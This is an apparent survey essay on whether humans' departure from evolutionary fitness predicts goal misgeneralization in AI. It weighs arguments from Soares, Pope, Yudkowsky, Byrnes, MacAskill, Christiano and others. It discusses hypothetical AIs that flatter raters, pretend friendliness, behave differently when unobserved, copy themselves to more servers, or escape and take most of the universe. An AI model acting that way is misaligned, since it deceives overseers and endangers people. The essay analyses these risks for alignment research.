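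Byrnes thinks the reward for approval has to start with the senses, in encounters with other people, and then extends to situations with a similar meaning, such as online praise. This is possible partly because a person uses the same concept of happiness for herself and for others. He thinks this process works for certain social goals but would not work for fitness, because no everyday experience resembles a rise in the frequency of one's genes. His theory is speculative, and as far as he knows, some of the groups of neurons it requires have not been discovered.

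If Byrnes is right, Tyre's narrow claim still holds but is less reassuring. Selection did produce a motive that people can pursue through plans and institutions their ancestors never imagined. But selection could do so because other people's reactions supply constant feedback, which doesn't show that it could have produced a similar motive for just any abstract concept.

The two accounts may also predict different behaviour in future. Byrnes mentions the possibility that people will become addicted to flattering digital companions. Praise from a chatbot that no other human heard might satisfy someone who wanted to feel admired, but it would give little to someone who wanted standing in a community.

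### Wanting children

The desire for children is closer to fitness than the desire for status is. In *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, the pseudonymous PavleMiha thinks the usual story about condoms is incomplete. People invented condoms, but a surprising number stopped using them because they wanted a family. Some go through IVF, which involves none of the pleasure of sex, to have a baby.

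PavleMiha does not think people maximize fitness. In the discussion of the post, PavleMiha accepted that falling populations point to worse alignment, and that men's lack of interest in sperm donation shows a deep mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions. PavleMiha would call alignment truly bad only if a species had no children at all or destroyed itself.

One critic answered that fertility slightly below replacement differs from zero only in how long extinction takes. That is correct if the rate never changes, but the difference is large. At a constant 1.9 children per woman, with a replacement level of 2.1, eight billion people would take about 90 generations to fall to a million. With no births, the last people would die within about a century.

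The more serious reply is that wanting children is another proxy for genetic fitness, like wanting sex. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares grants that his readers probably want children and love the ones they have, but doubts that they care whether the children have genomes. The small families in the Swedish registers support him, since larger families would probably have left more descendants.

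PavleMiha is right that a strong drive to raise children has survived contraception, and Soares is right that it isn't a drive for fitness. Their disagreement matters mainly for whether we compare the goal that an AI's developers intend with fitness or with the desire for children. If we choose fitness, the survival of a proxy for it is not very reassuring. The human record looks much better if we choose the desire for children.

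PavleMiha also liked how people pursue families. A couple with three children rarely feel driven to have sixteen, and PavleMiha would like artificial agents to be similarly persistent without going to extremes. One commenter suspected that this is the normal result when a training process produces an agent with goals, because it is hard to produce one that maximizes a simple quantity, but added that this would not by itself make such an agent safe.

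### Sexual desire

Sexual desire is a clearer case of a drive that selection instilled reliably but aimed imprecisely. Beren, who writes about AI and neuroscience, finds its reliability remarkable because it appears at puberty, after the brain has spent more than a decade learning from experiences that the genome could not control. The new drive attaches to particular people as well as to a kind of act.

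Ordinary learning from reward does not easily explain sexual desire. If people learned to want sex by trying it and enjoying it, the desire would come after the experience, but it usually comes first. It also often survives bad first experiences, although severe abuse can have lasting effects. Sexual skill, however, comes only with practice. Beren infers that the drive must be fairly simple, since the genome can specify the desire but not the ability. Teenagers learn about sex from other people before they have it, so learning may contribute more to the desire than this argument implies.

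In *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, the forum version of the essay, Beren roughly estimates selection's success rate at above 95%, counting only heterosexual desire as a success because that is what led to children. Beren also thinks pornography has had surprisingly little effect on sexual behaviour, given how different it is from anything in the ancestral environment.

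Yet Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that human brains make sex pleasurable without first checking whether it could lead to reproduction. A reader of the forum version objected that the case does not demonstrate alignment, because sexual desire is an imperfect proxy that doesn't point at fitness at all. The objection is fair if fitness is the standard, but it doesn't affect Beren's observation that selection can instil a strong drive in nearly everyone and that the drive lasts when conditions change.

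### If developers want the drive itself

Selection favored drives such as parental love only because they increased fitness. Developers who train an AI to be honest, by contrast, want honesty largely for its own sake. If the AI remained as attached to honesty in new conditions as people are to sex and status, the developers would have most of what they wanted, even if honesty no longer served some further purpose. Beren thinks we would be in a good position if we could give an AI a drive to be aligned that is as strong as the human sex drive.

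Dynomight adds that people don't lose their drives when they learn where the drives came from. Writing an essay that made the seven motives look accidental and rather grubby didn't make Dynomight any less interested in pursuing them. An AI that understood exactly how training had made it honest might likewise still care about honesty.

Developers can't avoid splitting goals, though. They want AI to be good for people, which is too vague to score, so they train for things like honesty and helpfulness and hope that these add up to it. They may not, just as people's evolved drives left them with no interest in sperm banks. Approval is a tempting sub-goal because it is easy to measure, but Byrnes traces human lying, sugar-coating and sycophancy to the same reward that makes people want to help.

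Imprecision in a drive would also matter more to AI developers than it does to people in love. An AI's drive to help people could persist under new conditions, as sexual desire has in humans, and still be satisfied by substitutes. For example, the AI might find thanks from simulated users as satisfying as helping a real person.

The balance between drives can shift even if every drive survives. People still have all seven motives, yet they have far fewer children than they used to. A woman who postpones having children to build a career may want both children and status as much as her great-grandmother did, but the two now conflict more often. Similarly, an AI trained to be honest, helpful and cautious might keep all three motives and still sacrifice the one its developers cared about most when it faces a situation they never tested.

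Such choices may also be harder to foresee in a machine than in a person. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that unfamiliar motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply them in a new case. But it finds some reassurance in how well current systems already behave on inputs unlike their training, even if a complicated mix of strange drives produces that behaviour.

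Dynomight is less comfortable, partly because an AI may face a much larger change of conditions than humans have, and partly because culture might push AI systems away from the goals their developers gave them, whereas human culture often encourages people to have children. If AI agents exchange messages, the ideas that spread best may be those that lead agents to copy themselves to more servers, whatever goals their developers trained them to pursue.

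## Thought experiments about extreme options and partial care

Nobody has lived through a change of conditions as large as the one Dynomight fears for AI, so anyone who wants to know what people would do in one has to imagine it. Soares did this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which he wrote in 2022 because people kept disputing his claim that humans don't maximize fitness. He thought they were running three claims together:

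- Humans do not literally optimize for fitness, and they regularly give some of it up for other things they value.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
- Niceness is not something minds acquire by default, so AIs will not hand humanity a significant part of the universe out of a cooperative spirit.

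He hoped the claim about humans would be uncontroversial, argued for the claim about an AI's goodness, and left the claim about its niceness for another essay. Pope accepts the claim about humans but rejects both predictions about AI.

### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and paintings with a mental module that serves the same functions, such as leading you to settle somewhere safe with plenty of food, but does so better because it calculates further ahead. The offer also makes you more attractive, by exactly enough to offset any loss of mates from being unable to enjoy art. Soares would refuse. He asks readers to notice whether they object because they would have fewer children, nieces and nephews, or because they are attached to the enjoyment itself.

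He also imagines a future in which your children move from biological bodies to silicon, and asks whether you would protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake. A parent who wanted only copies of her genes would have to protest.

In Soares's harshest case, someone offers to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. This would be about the best offer a fitness maximizer could get, but Soares thinks it is obviously a bad one for him. He adds that he would gladly die if the replacement used his atoms to bring about what he would want after much more knowledge and reflection, so he isn't objecting only to dying. The comparison is imperfect, though, because he would expect that replacement to bring him back before long, and one that cared only about his genes would have little reason to.

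Yudkowsky and Soares described a gentler case in 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, which makes her immune to every illness and lengthens her healthy life. It doesn't change her personality and has no harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, and that some people would hold out at first but nearly everyone would have the treatment once it was cheap, reliable and proven. This is a better test than being killed and replaced, because the parent loses only the genes. Some infertile patients would apparently make a similar trade, giving up a genetic link for a better chance of a baby.

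For the case to be a real test, the treatment has to discard the genetic sequence as well as the DNA. If the new machinery stored the same sequence in a sturdier molecule, a parent who cared about copying the information in DNA, rather than the DNA itself, could accept the treatment without giving anything up. A commenter who writes as TurnTrout raised the same ambiguity as an objection to the silicon question. Most parents would probably still accept a treatment that discarded the sequence, but that is a guess about a choice nobody has faced.

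Soares agrees that evolution isn't coherent enough to have wanted one reading rather than the other. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might see human wishes the same way. It could recognize that people would hate its plans on some readings of what they want, yet conclude that people have no clear goals for it to respect.

### Would a fitness maximizer say yes?

Martin Randall, another commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, doubts that the answers reveal anything. He argues that agreeing to such an offer would usually be bad for a person's fitness in the present culture, so a secret fitness maximizer would refuse too. Alex Flint replied that people can at least ask themselves in private. Randall answered that people are imperfect liars, so a fitness maximizer might do best by deceiving herself as well.

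Randall is right that a refusal is weak evidence, but his argument only explains away what people say and think. A man who secretly cared about nothing except his genes could turn Soares down in public and still apply to a sperm bank, and hardly any men do. (Randall found that banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, which he thinks makes this evidence less decisive.)

Pasha Kamyshev says he thought as Soares does until he married and had a child. He would now consider giving up the enjoyment of sights to have ten more children with his wife, if it were painless, they had enough resources for a good start, and he kept abilities such as spatial reasoning. He also cares whether his children have genomes. A fitness maximizer would give up that enjoyment for even a hundredth of an extra child on average, and wouldn't mind who the other parent was. Kamyshev's conditions are what someone who loves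 family life would ask for. He points out that soldiers die to benefit their families and nations, but love and loyalty explain that at least as well as a wish to spread genes.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who thought that humans are mediocre fitness maximizers, knows people who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. Rob Bensinger proposed testing what such parents want by supposing that they could get more grandchildren by making their children less happy, less intelligent or less stable. A parent who maximized fitness would be strongly tempted, so one who recoiled would show that she cares about her children's happiness for its own sake. Swedish parents in the twentieth century faced a mild version of this choice, between more descendants and better school marks, and most had small families.

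### Why the gap might grow

Today nearly everybody who raises a family passes on their genes, because having biological children is the easiest way to get one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this overlap to shrink as technology offers other ways. Suppose a couple rate an ordinary child at 10 and a treated child, who will never fall ill but won't carry their genes, at 12. Once the treatment exists, they stop passing on their genes, even though their desires haven't changed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the present overlap is partly due to a lack of alternatives, and people with more options would keep less of the original objective than the overlap suggests.

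The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports this forecast by arguing that "humanity has taken the bargain" whenever a technology has let people have more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction. That is too sweeping, since some religious communities refuse contraception and have been growing fast. A similar minority might refuse to replace its children's DNA, and would then carry all the remaining human genes.

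That minority could be very large. The commenter lc imagines an optimist who expects a spacefaring civilization to contain many orders of magnitude more people with ordinary bodies based on something like DNA than are alive today. Most people in that future might do nothing for their genes while Cannell's count of gene copies reached a new high. The forecast of a growing gap is therefore about the fraction of people's efforts that serves their genes, not the number of copies.

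Soares has a more general reason to expect the gap to grow. He says the best options often lie at extremes, where two concepts that agree in ordinary cases tend to differ widely. TurnTrout thinks this argument would also predict bad misalignment in cases where there is none. He imagines a copy of himself that also values coffee at $40 a month and still does on reflection. If the copy became enormously powerful, the two of them presumably wouldn't be badly misaligned, since the copy would build roughly the future he wanted and drink some coffee.

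*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, describes a superintelligence with every human value except a desire for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, because anyone skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could probably stop it before it escaped with the work unfinished. Both this AI and the coffee drinker differ from a human in a single respect, but only the AI ruins the future. An extra desire does little harm if it takes few resources to satisfy, while a missing one can do a great deal, because nothing then stops the agent from sacrificing what that desire would have protected.

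Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, analyses a model of such omissions. The world has several valuable features, each of which uses up resources, and an agent maximizes a proxy that counts only some of them. It ends by driving every feature it doesn't count to the lowest possible level, because resources spent there could have raised the proxy instead. In one example the features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

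2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best attainable world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An agent that counts only happiness raises it to 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total is 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but an improvement if it started with 2 of each.

Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was before if the proxy leaves out a feature so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for minimizing it. The result doesn't establish how soon this happens.

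Genes are not yet a neglected feature in this sense, because parents give up almost nothing by keeping them. If the DNA treatment were available, keeping them would expose the child to illnesses the treatment could have prevented.

Near-perfect agreement in values is not enough for safety either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction with two switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.0 passes any test that permits disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and then crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, such an agent exists for any test that permits some disagreement, however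 little.

An agent can also do badly while caring about everything that people care about. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, describes an AI that buys ingredients and plans meals for a restaurant. The AI values the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but may weigh them differently than the owners do. Its best plan could then be to serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

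These theorems show that such agents are possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. In the continuous case, the dangerous agent's values match ours except for thin spikes, one of them at the worst possible state of the world. Its inventors admit that it isn't particularly natural. The theorems also assume that the agent's power to optimize grows without limit. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit this power, such as quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one.

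### A small model of partial care

Whether a weak concern survives in a powerful agent depends on how the agent's satisfaction grows as it spends more. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. An agent has one unit of resources and spends a share *t* on the target and the rest on everything else. It gives the target a weight of 0.1 and everything else a weight of 0.9, and a given amount of resources produces as much of one as of the other.

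Suppose first that satisfaction is logarithmic, so that each doubling of what the agent spends on something adds the same amount. The agent maximizes

0.1 ln(*t*) + 0.9 ln(1 − *t*)

This is highest when a small amount of extra resources would add equal value on either side, which means 0.1/*t* = 0.9/(1 − *t*). Solving gives *t* = 0.1, so the target gets 10% of the resources.

If satisfaction is linear, every unit spent on the target is as good as the last, however much the agent already has. It maximizes

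0.1*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*) = 0.9 − 0.8*t*

This is highest when *t* is zero, so the target gets nothing, even though its weight hasn't changed. The linear agent would spend on the target only if it cost less than a ninth as much as everything else, and then the target would get the whole budget. With square roots, which fall between these cases, the target gets 1.2%.

Suppose that the logarithmic agent wants something that used to come with the target, rather than the target itself, as parents may want a family rather than to pass on their genome. If a perfect substitute takes even slightly fewer resources than the target, the agent still devotes 10% of its resources to what it wants, but all of that goes to the substitute. If concern for the target itself makes up 0.01 of the 0.1 weight, the target gets 2% of the agent's resources when the substitute takes half as many resources as the target,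 and this share falls towards 1% as the substitute takes fewer still.

In everyday life people seem closer to the logarithmic agent, since few spend everything on one desire. A weak human concern for genes could therefore survive a great increase in wealth. It is more vulnerable to cheap substitutes such as the DNA treatment.

### Would an AI that cared a little spare us?

In MIRI's *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that an AI would leave humanity alone just because doing so would take so little of its resources. He puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap to let this light through. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send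 the money unless he has some reason to want to.

In the logarithmic model, a weight of half a billionth on humanity would be enough for the AI to leave Earth its sunlight. A weaker assumption might also be enough. Yudkowsky expects that an AI with a hundred odd desires would have at least one that extra energy could always satisfy a little further. If that desire is linear and the concern for humanity is logarithmic, humanity's share shrinks towards zero as the AI gains resources, but the amount humanity receives stays the same. People who need one planet can live on a fixed amount. According to MIRI, keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

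Both calculations assume that the AI wants the right thing, at least slightly. Soares accepts that this would be enough to save our lives. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that horses are no longer much use for transport, but some are still around because people like them. An AI that liked having humans around more than it liked whatever it could make from their atoms would keep them too. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI like humans in this way.

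Yudkowsky and Soares reply at greater length in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. They argue that an AI with some humanlike values is very different from one that has all human values at a low weight. They also argue that desires distort one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that torment animals and the mosquitoes that kill children, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways.

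Even if an AI faintly wished for "free people getting what they want", the result could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They doubt that the wish would arise at all, because picking up desires from every idea one meets seems to them like a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure.

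A long list of bad outcomes doesn't show that they are likely, since some ways of caring may be much more common than others. An agent that cares about someone can usually ask what she wants. Our treatment of animals is mixed evidence. People have bred dogs they love into shapes that make breathing hard, yet most owners who learn that a dog is in pain try to stop it. Humans could also explain their objections to an AI far better than a dog can explain its objections to us. Asking helps less if the AI also influences the answers. One of the supplement's examples is an AI that lets humanity grow and change but nudges it towards the AI's own strange tastes, and people might agree to every step.

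Yudkowsky and Soares would consider even the happiest version, in which a few humans flourish on a small reserve while the AI takes the rest of the universe, a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because they think humanity could have filled the stars with life. The commenter lc says the difference between getting nothing and getting 10⁻¹⁸ of the possible value is "basically nothing" but not literally nothing. But slight care from the AI would matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants her family to live.

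### Whether niceness is a default

The hope for slight care would be stronger if minds that grow up among other minds tended to become kind. Soares argues against this view in *Niceness is unnatural*, but first lays out the case for it. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, and people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so sincere concern for others seems to have been a successful strategy. An AI that has to get along with other agents during training might acquire it too.

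Soares replies that kindness spread among humans because it helped them win allies, and that an AI could win allies by other means. It could build a reputation for honesty, let others inspect its reasoning or merge with them. If it adopted some of its allies' goals, it might differ from us in how many it adopted, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as cheating. He also suspects that humans feel empathy partly because they understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. If an AI's mind worked very differently from a human's, imagining someone's pain might not trouble it.

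These arguments show that kindness is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is rare. Humans, the only intelligent species we can examine, did become kind to some extent, though one case can't settle how common kindness is. Human kindness also complicates the lesson from fitness, because evolution gave people some concern for creatures weaker than themselves even though it left them indifferent to fitness. Kindness is itself a proxy that spread because it helped people leave descendants, and it now benefits horses and strangers who do nothing for our genes.

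Soares doubts that a similar concern would last in an AI that examined its own motives. He imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When the AI notices this inconsistency, it might extend its niceness to people it can't see, as many humans have done, or it might decide the niceness was a mistake and remove it.

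## Whether the human case transfers to gradient descent

Soares's doubts about kindness in machines and the rest of the argument from evolution depend on gradient descent shaping a mind in roughly the way natural selection did. Pope agrees with Soares about how humans turned out, but attributes it to features of natural selection that no AI developer would copy.

### Separate training runs

Natural selection, as Pope describes it, works on two levels. It adjusts the genome only once a generation. The genome builds a brain with certain innate rewards and a way of learning, and the brain then learns from experience for the rest of the person's life. Even if a brain updates only twice a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection makes one. The brain's updates depend on pleasure, pain and errors in its own predictions, none of which refers to fitness. When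 the person dies, everything the brain learned is lost except what other people have picked up.

On this account, a Stone Age forager and a modern accountant are two systems of nearly the same design that learned from different experience, not one trained system in two settings. Suppose a developer takes two identical untrained networks and trains one on French novels and the other on chess games. The two would be expected to behave differently, and nobody would call the difference goal misgeneralization, which requires a single trained system in two settings. Developers usually train one set of parameters and then deploy that same set. If Pope is right, the human shortfall gives no reason to expect a large change in behavior at deployment.

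Brains learn from the pleasure of sex, the approval of neighbours and the exhaustion of looking after a sixth baby, not from fitness. People who first get contraceptives as adults therefore only look like a counterexample. Births in most of Asia and Latin America fell markedly within about twenty years, so many couples who had grown up under the old conditions must have changed their behaviour partway through life. That change fit the rewards their brains had learned from, because contraception let them have more of what they liked and less of what they didn't.

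The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, is not reassured by this. He argues that if every generation is a new training run, then what people end up wanting depends heavily on the details of what they learn from and the conditions in which they learn it. Developers will also train each more capable system on new data with new methods, so he sees no reason to expect good results. The reply is fair, but it describes a different danger. If a goal goes wrong during training, developers who know how to look can find it before they release the system, which they can't do if it goes wrong only afterwards.

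Pope replied to Mowshowitz that the human case supports a general tendency of optimization to produce such breaks only if the break is much more likely with that tendency than without it. Pope thinks the two levels of natural selection would have produced the break either way. Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 50% chance before looking at humans, and the human outcome was certain if the tendency exists. After looking at humans, that chance rises to 100% if the outcome was impossible without the tendency, rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, if the outcome had a 60% chance without it, and stays at 50% if the outcome was certain either way.

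He illustrates this with an agent that simply does what its rewards have taught it. He thinks real agents are not quite like this, but are closer to it than most of his opponents believe. Such agents would cause little trouble in AI development. But if natural selection had produced them, ancestral and modern people would still differ greatly, because each generation learns from different experience.

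Mowshowitz replies that if people had turned out to strive consciously for fitness, and civilization had taken millions of years to develop, it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI. So what we actually observe must also be some evidence. He is right unless the outcome was inevitable, and the two levels don't seem to make it inevitable. The genome could have given people a stronger wish for grandchildren or a weaker one for status, which would have made the shortfall smaller. The human case is therefore still some evidence about AI, though much weaker than it would be if natural selection and AI training worked alike.

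Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in the same way. For most of history, nearly everything each generation learned was lost when its members died. Once people could pass knowledge on, even a ten-thousandth of it was enough, by his estimate, to make culture advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already keep what a system has learned, so he argues that AI has no similar sudden gain to come from this source. Mowshowitz answers that an AI that does AI research, or collects training data for its successors, is much like a person who finds better ways to teach children. Pope had already named both as routes to rapid progress, but he expected them to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave time for experiments. This matters because Soares expects alignment to fail just when abilities suddenly increase.

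### An AI that goes on learning

Pope's argument works best for a system that stops learning when its training ends. Byrnes objected at the time that humans can work out new things without a teacher, and so can AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He expected future AI to have this ability too. Such an AI would have two levels of its own: the rewards its developers wrote, and a mind that kept learning from those rewards in situations the developers never saw.

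In a 2025 review of the debate over the sharp left turn, Byrnes agrees with the critics that natural selection is not a close match for AI development. He replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives early humans their innate drives and can watch how they develop. The humans keep learning and building on one another's ideas, and they end up living in ways that Ev did not foresee. This version avoids the objection that selection is blind. It also makes misgeneralization look worse for an AI that keeps learning, because the AI's knowledge and options grow while its developers' plans for it do not change.

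How much Ev should have foreseen is debatable. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, thinks that aliens who studied ancestral humans could have predicted that a technological civilization would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. The pessimist, Doomimir, agrees that sane aliens could have, but expects them to predict equally strange desires in language models.

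Pope rejects any analogy between programmers and natural selection. Programmers choose a training method for reasons unrelated to how selection produced the brain, so he thinks we can learn no more from selection about their mistakes than about anyone else's. That is a good reason not to estimate a failure rate from human history, but it doesn't remove Byrnes's concern, which would be just as serious if humans had never evolved.

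### A small genome and billions of parameters

The human genome contains about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

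Selection also accumulates information slowly. In the simplest models, if one offspring in eight survives to breed, selection has picked one possibility from eight, which is three bits of information per generation. That information goes only into the genome, so selection can change what people want only by favoring gene variants that alter how the brain grows, so that after years of learning a person tends to want something slightly different. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of the network itself.

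Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think this difference undermines the argument from evolution. They compare natural selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the outer process's objective, but they think this tells us very little about a network that developers train directly on data they know. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, which also adjusts the connections that produce behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for," just as a child who grows up where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too.

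The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and hopes to see all work automated. They published the essay on the company's blog and open it by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the argument from evolution being wrong, but their point about the genome doesn't depend on their motives, and others with no stake in the company have also made it.

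Their example is less reassuring than they suggest. It shows that a culture can instil a belief in a child, but not how that belief will generalize when the child grows up and moves to a city full of banks. Medieval merchants whose church forbade usury found many ways to charge interest under other names. They hadn't rejected what they learned as children, but they applied it in a way their teachers would not have liked. Human learning may be the better comparison, but it also provides plenty of examples of drift.

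In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a narrow bottleneck, but argue that AI's lack of one makes things worse. They reason that our ancestors needed to look like good friends long before they were clever enough to know when betrayal was safe. Because a genome has no room for complete instructions for lying, the simplest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend was to build one that really was a good friend, at least some of the time. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that talks like a friend without being one.

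They compare a language model in training to someone in a box who must predict the conversation of very alien creatures from trillions of examples. That person could learn to predict what the creatures say when drunk without getting drunk, and what they say about loyalty without becoming loyal. According to *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, gradient descent also doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't produce empathy by the shortcut that Soares suspects natural selection took.

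This reply is compatible with what Barnett and colleagues say about control, because gradient descent can fit a system's behaviour to its training much more tightly than natural selection could and still leave open what produces that behaviour. Whether training is more likely to produce sincere concern or a vast collection of friendly phrases depends partly on how strongly training is biased toward simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it has some such bias, though a much weaker one than natural selection has. Davis's Simplicia thinks this bias is the reason neural networks generalize at all. If so, it could favour real concern for people over thousands of separate rules about how to sound concerned, but it could also favour a simple wish to please whoever is giving the scores.

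A mind made of many shallow patterns would also seem unlikely to pursue an alien goal single-mindedly. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the language models of 2024 were roughly like this, with a huge number of patterns but limited depth. They found the 2025 models already less shallow and expected the gap with humans to close eventually. So the size of the genome explains why selection had poor control over human motives, but not what motives better control would have produced.

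### A concept that the genome lacks

Natural selection was also limited to proxies for fitness, partly because the genome doesn't contain the concept of fitness and nobody could state it properly before Hamilton.

A language model learns the concept of inclusive genetic fitness from its training data, along with honesty, consent and the difference between flattering people and helping them. It can also describe what its developers want from it, sometimes in detail, because some developers write long documents about the character they hope it will have and train it on them. Gradient descent can then strengthen the link between a concept the model already has and its behavior. For example, a model may recognize that a user is caught up in a delusion, and training can make that recognition lead to a gentle correction. This should make misgeneralization milder than in the human case, because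 the intended goal is at least one of the things training can reinforce.

One reply is that understanding a goal is different from having it. A language model that has only been pretrained can imitate a cruel character as easily as a kind one, and it understands both. Soares observes that people came to understand genetic fitness without coming to want it.

The human case is weak evidence about what happens when training continues after an AI understands the intended goal. Hamilton published his rule for inclusive fitness in 1964, so selection has had only two or three generations to favour people who care about it, and most people have never heard of it. Developers, by contrast, can keep training a model for as long as they like after it has learned what honesty is. The human case would be comparable if biologists had explained inclusive fitness to the first humans and selection had then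 spent a million years favouring those who cared about it. Nobody knows how such people would have turned out, but they would surely have been more eager than people today to use opportunities such as sperm donation to have more children.

A more serious problem is that a model trained on a large amount of text also has concepts of many things that resemble what its developers want, such as what a rater would approve of or what a test is likely to check. If the honest answer is also the one raters approve of in every training example, a model that aims for approval will score the same as one that aims for honesty. If raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one, training will favour aiming for approval. So the model's concepts solve the problem of the intended goal being unavailable to learn, but not Yudkowsky's problem of a learned goal that agrees with the intended one only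 in the cases that training covered.

### How often feedback comes

AI training has far more of those cases than natural selection does. Fitness is a single score for a whole life, and it doesn't show which of a person's millions of actions improved it. A language model in its first stage of training gets a score for every word or part of a word it predicts.

*The Standard Analogy* uses this to explain why human desires look so arbitrary. Selection measured only which genes became more common and gave no guidance about how people should behave, so the drives that emerged depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply as much guidance as they want, and requiring a system to match billions of examples of the right output leaves much less room for strange drives that merely happen to score well. Simplicia adds that if we describe cows as bred for milk and not for fitness,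 we should describe humans as selected to mate, hunt and make allies, much as Sotala does. By that description, humans turned out roughly as they were selected to be.

Doomimir replies that language models seem helpful because training optimized them to seem helpful, and that ancestral humans would have seemed good at maximizing fitness too. He also thinks very few sets of goals would lead to a future that people survive. If such a future requires 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, only about one in 10³⁰ possible sets would do, and making models act more like humans might supply a few of those bits. The figure of 100 is invented, and the conclusion depends entirely on it. If ten bits were enough, about one set of goals in a thousand would do, and a few bits would be a large share of the precision needed. Simplicia suspects that less precision is needed and that a decent approximation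 of human values would preserve much of what matters.

Dense feedback is also available only for some aims. Developers can check a model's arithmetic within a second, but they can't as easily check whether its advice made someone's life better ten years later, or whether a society that relies on it will still govern itself in fifty years. For aims like these, feedback is about as rare as it was in natural selection, where it took roughly half a century for a person's grandchildren to be born. Developers therefore have to train on short-term signs of what they want. We should expect misgeneralization to be milder than in the human case on tasks that people can check quickly, with less improvement on the tasks that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

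### Developers who can test and correct

The philosopher Will MacAskill raised a broader objection in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that natural selection had no goal of producing creatures that would keep maximizing fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He accepted evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of how training works, or to show that a system doesn't automatically pursue its training objective in new conditions, but he thought it a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

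MacAskill listed several things that developers can do and natural selection could not. They can observe an AI in a very wide range of settings, including some designed to make it fail. They can shape an individual mind throughout its training. They can partly see how it works by examining its internal activity. They can also train it not to want power or copies of itself, whereas natural selection strongly favored the desire to spread.

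Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, had made a similar argument some years earlier. In his view, the human case shows that the problem exists but not how hard it is, because nothing in natural selection was aimed at keeping humans on target in new conditions. Developers who want an AI to care about one thing can train it on cases where other goals it might have would lead to different actions, and on cases where the AI seems to be unobserved. If selection had worked this way, every generation of early humans would have met some sucralose and some condoms, and the people who were fooled by them would have left fewer descendants, so few people would have wanted these products by the time chemists invented them.

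Christiano also expects developers to have AI help in overseeing training, whereas nothing oversaw natural selection. Before they build an AI far more intelligent than humans, they could build one nearly as intelligent and use it to oversee the training of the next.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the book. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution supports only the first step of a longer argument:

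- The link between training and the preferences it produces is complicated, and researchers don't understand it well.
- Some of the resulting complications are hard to notice and hard to fix.
- Some appear only after an AI has thought and learned for a long time, has corrected itself or has built other AIs.

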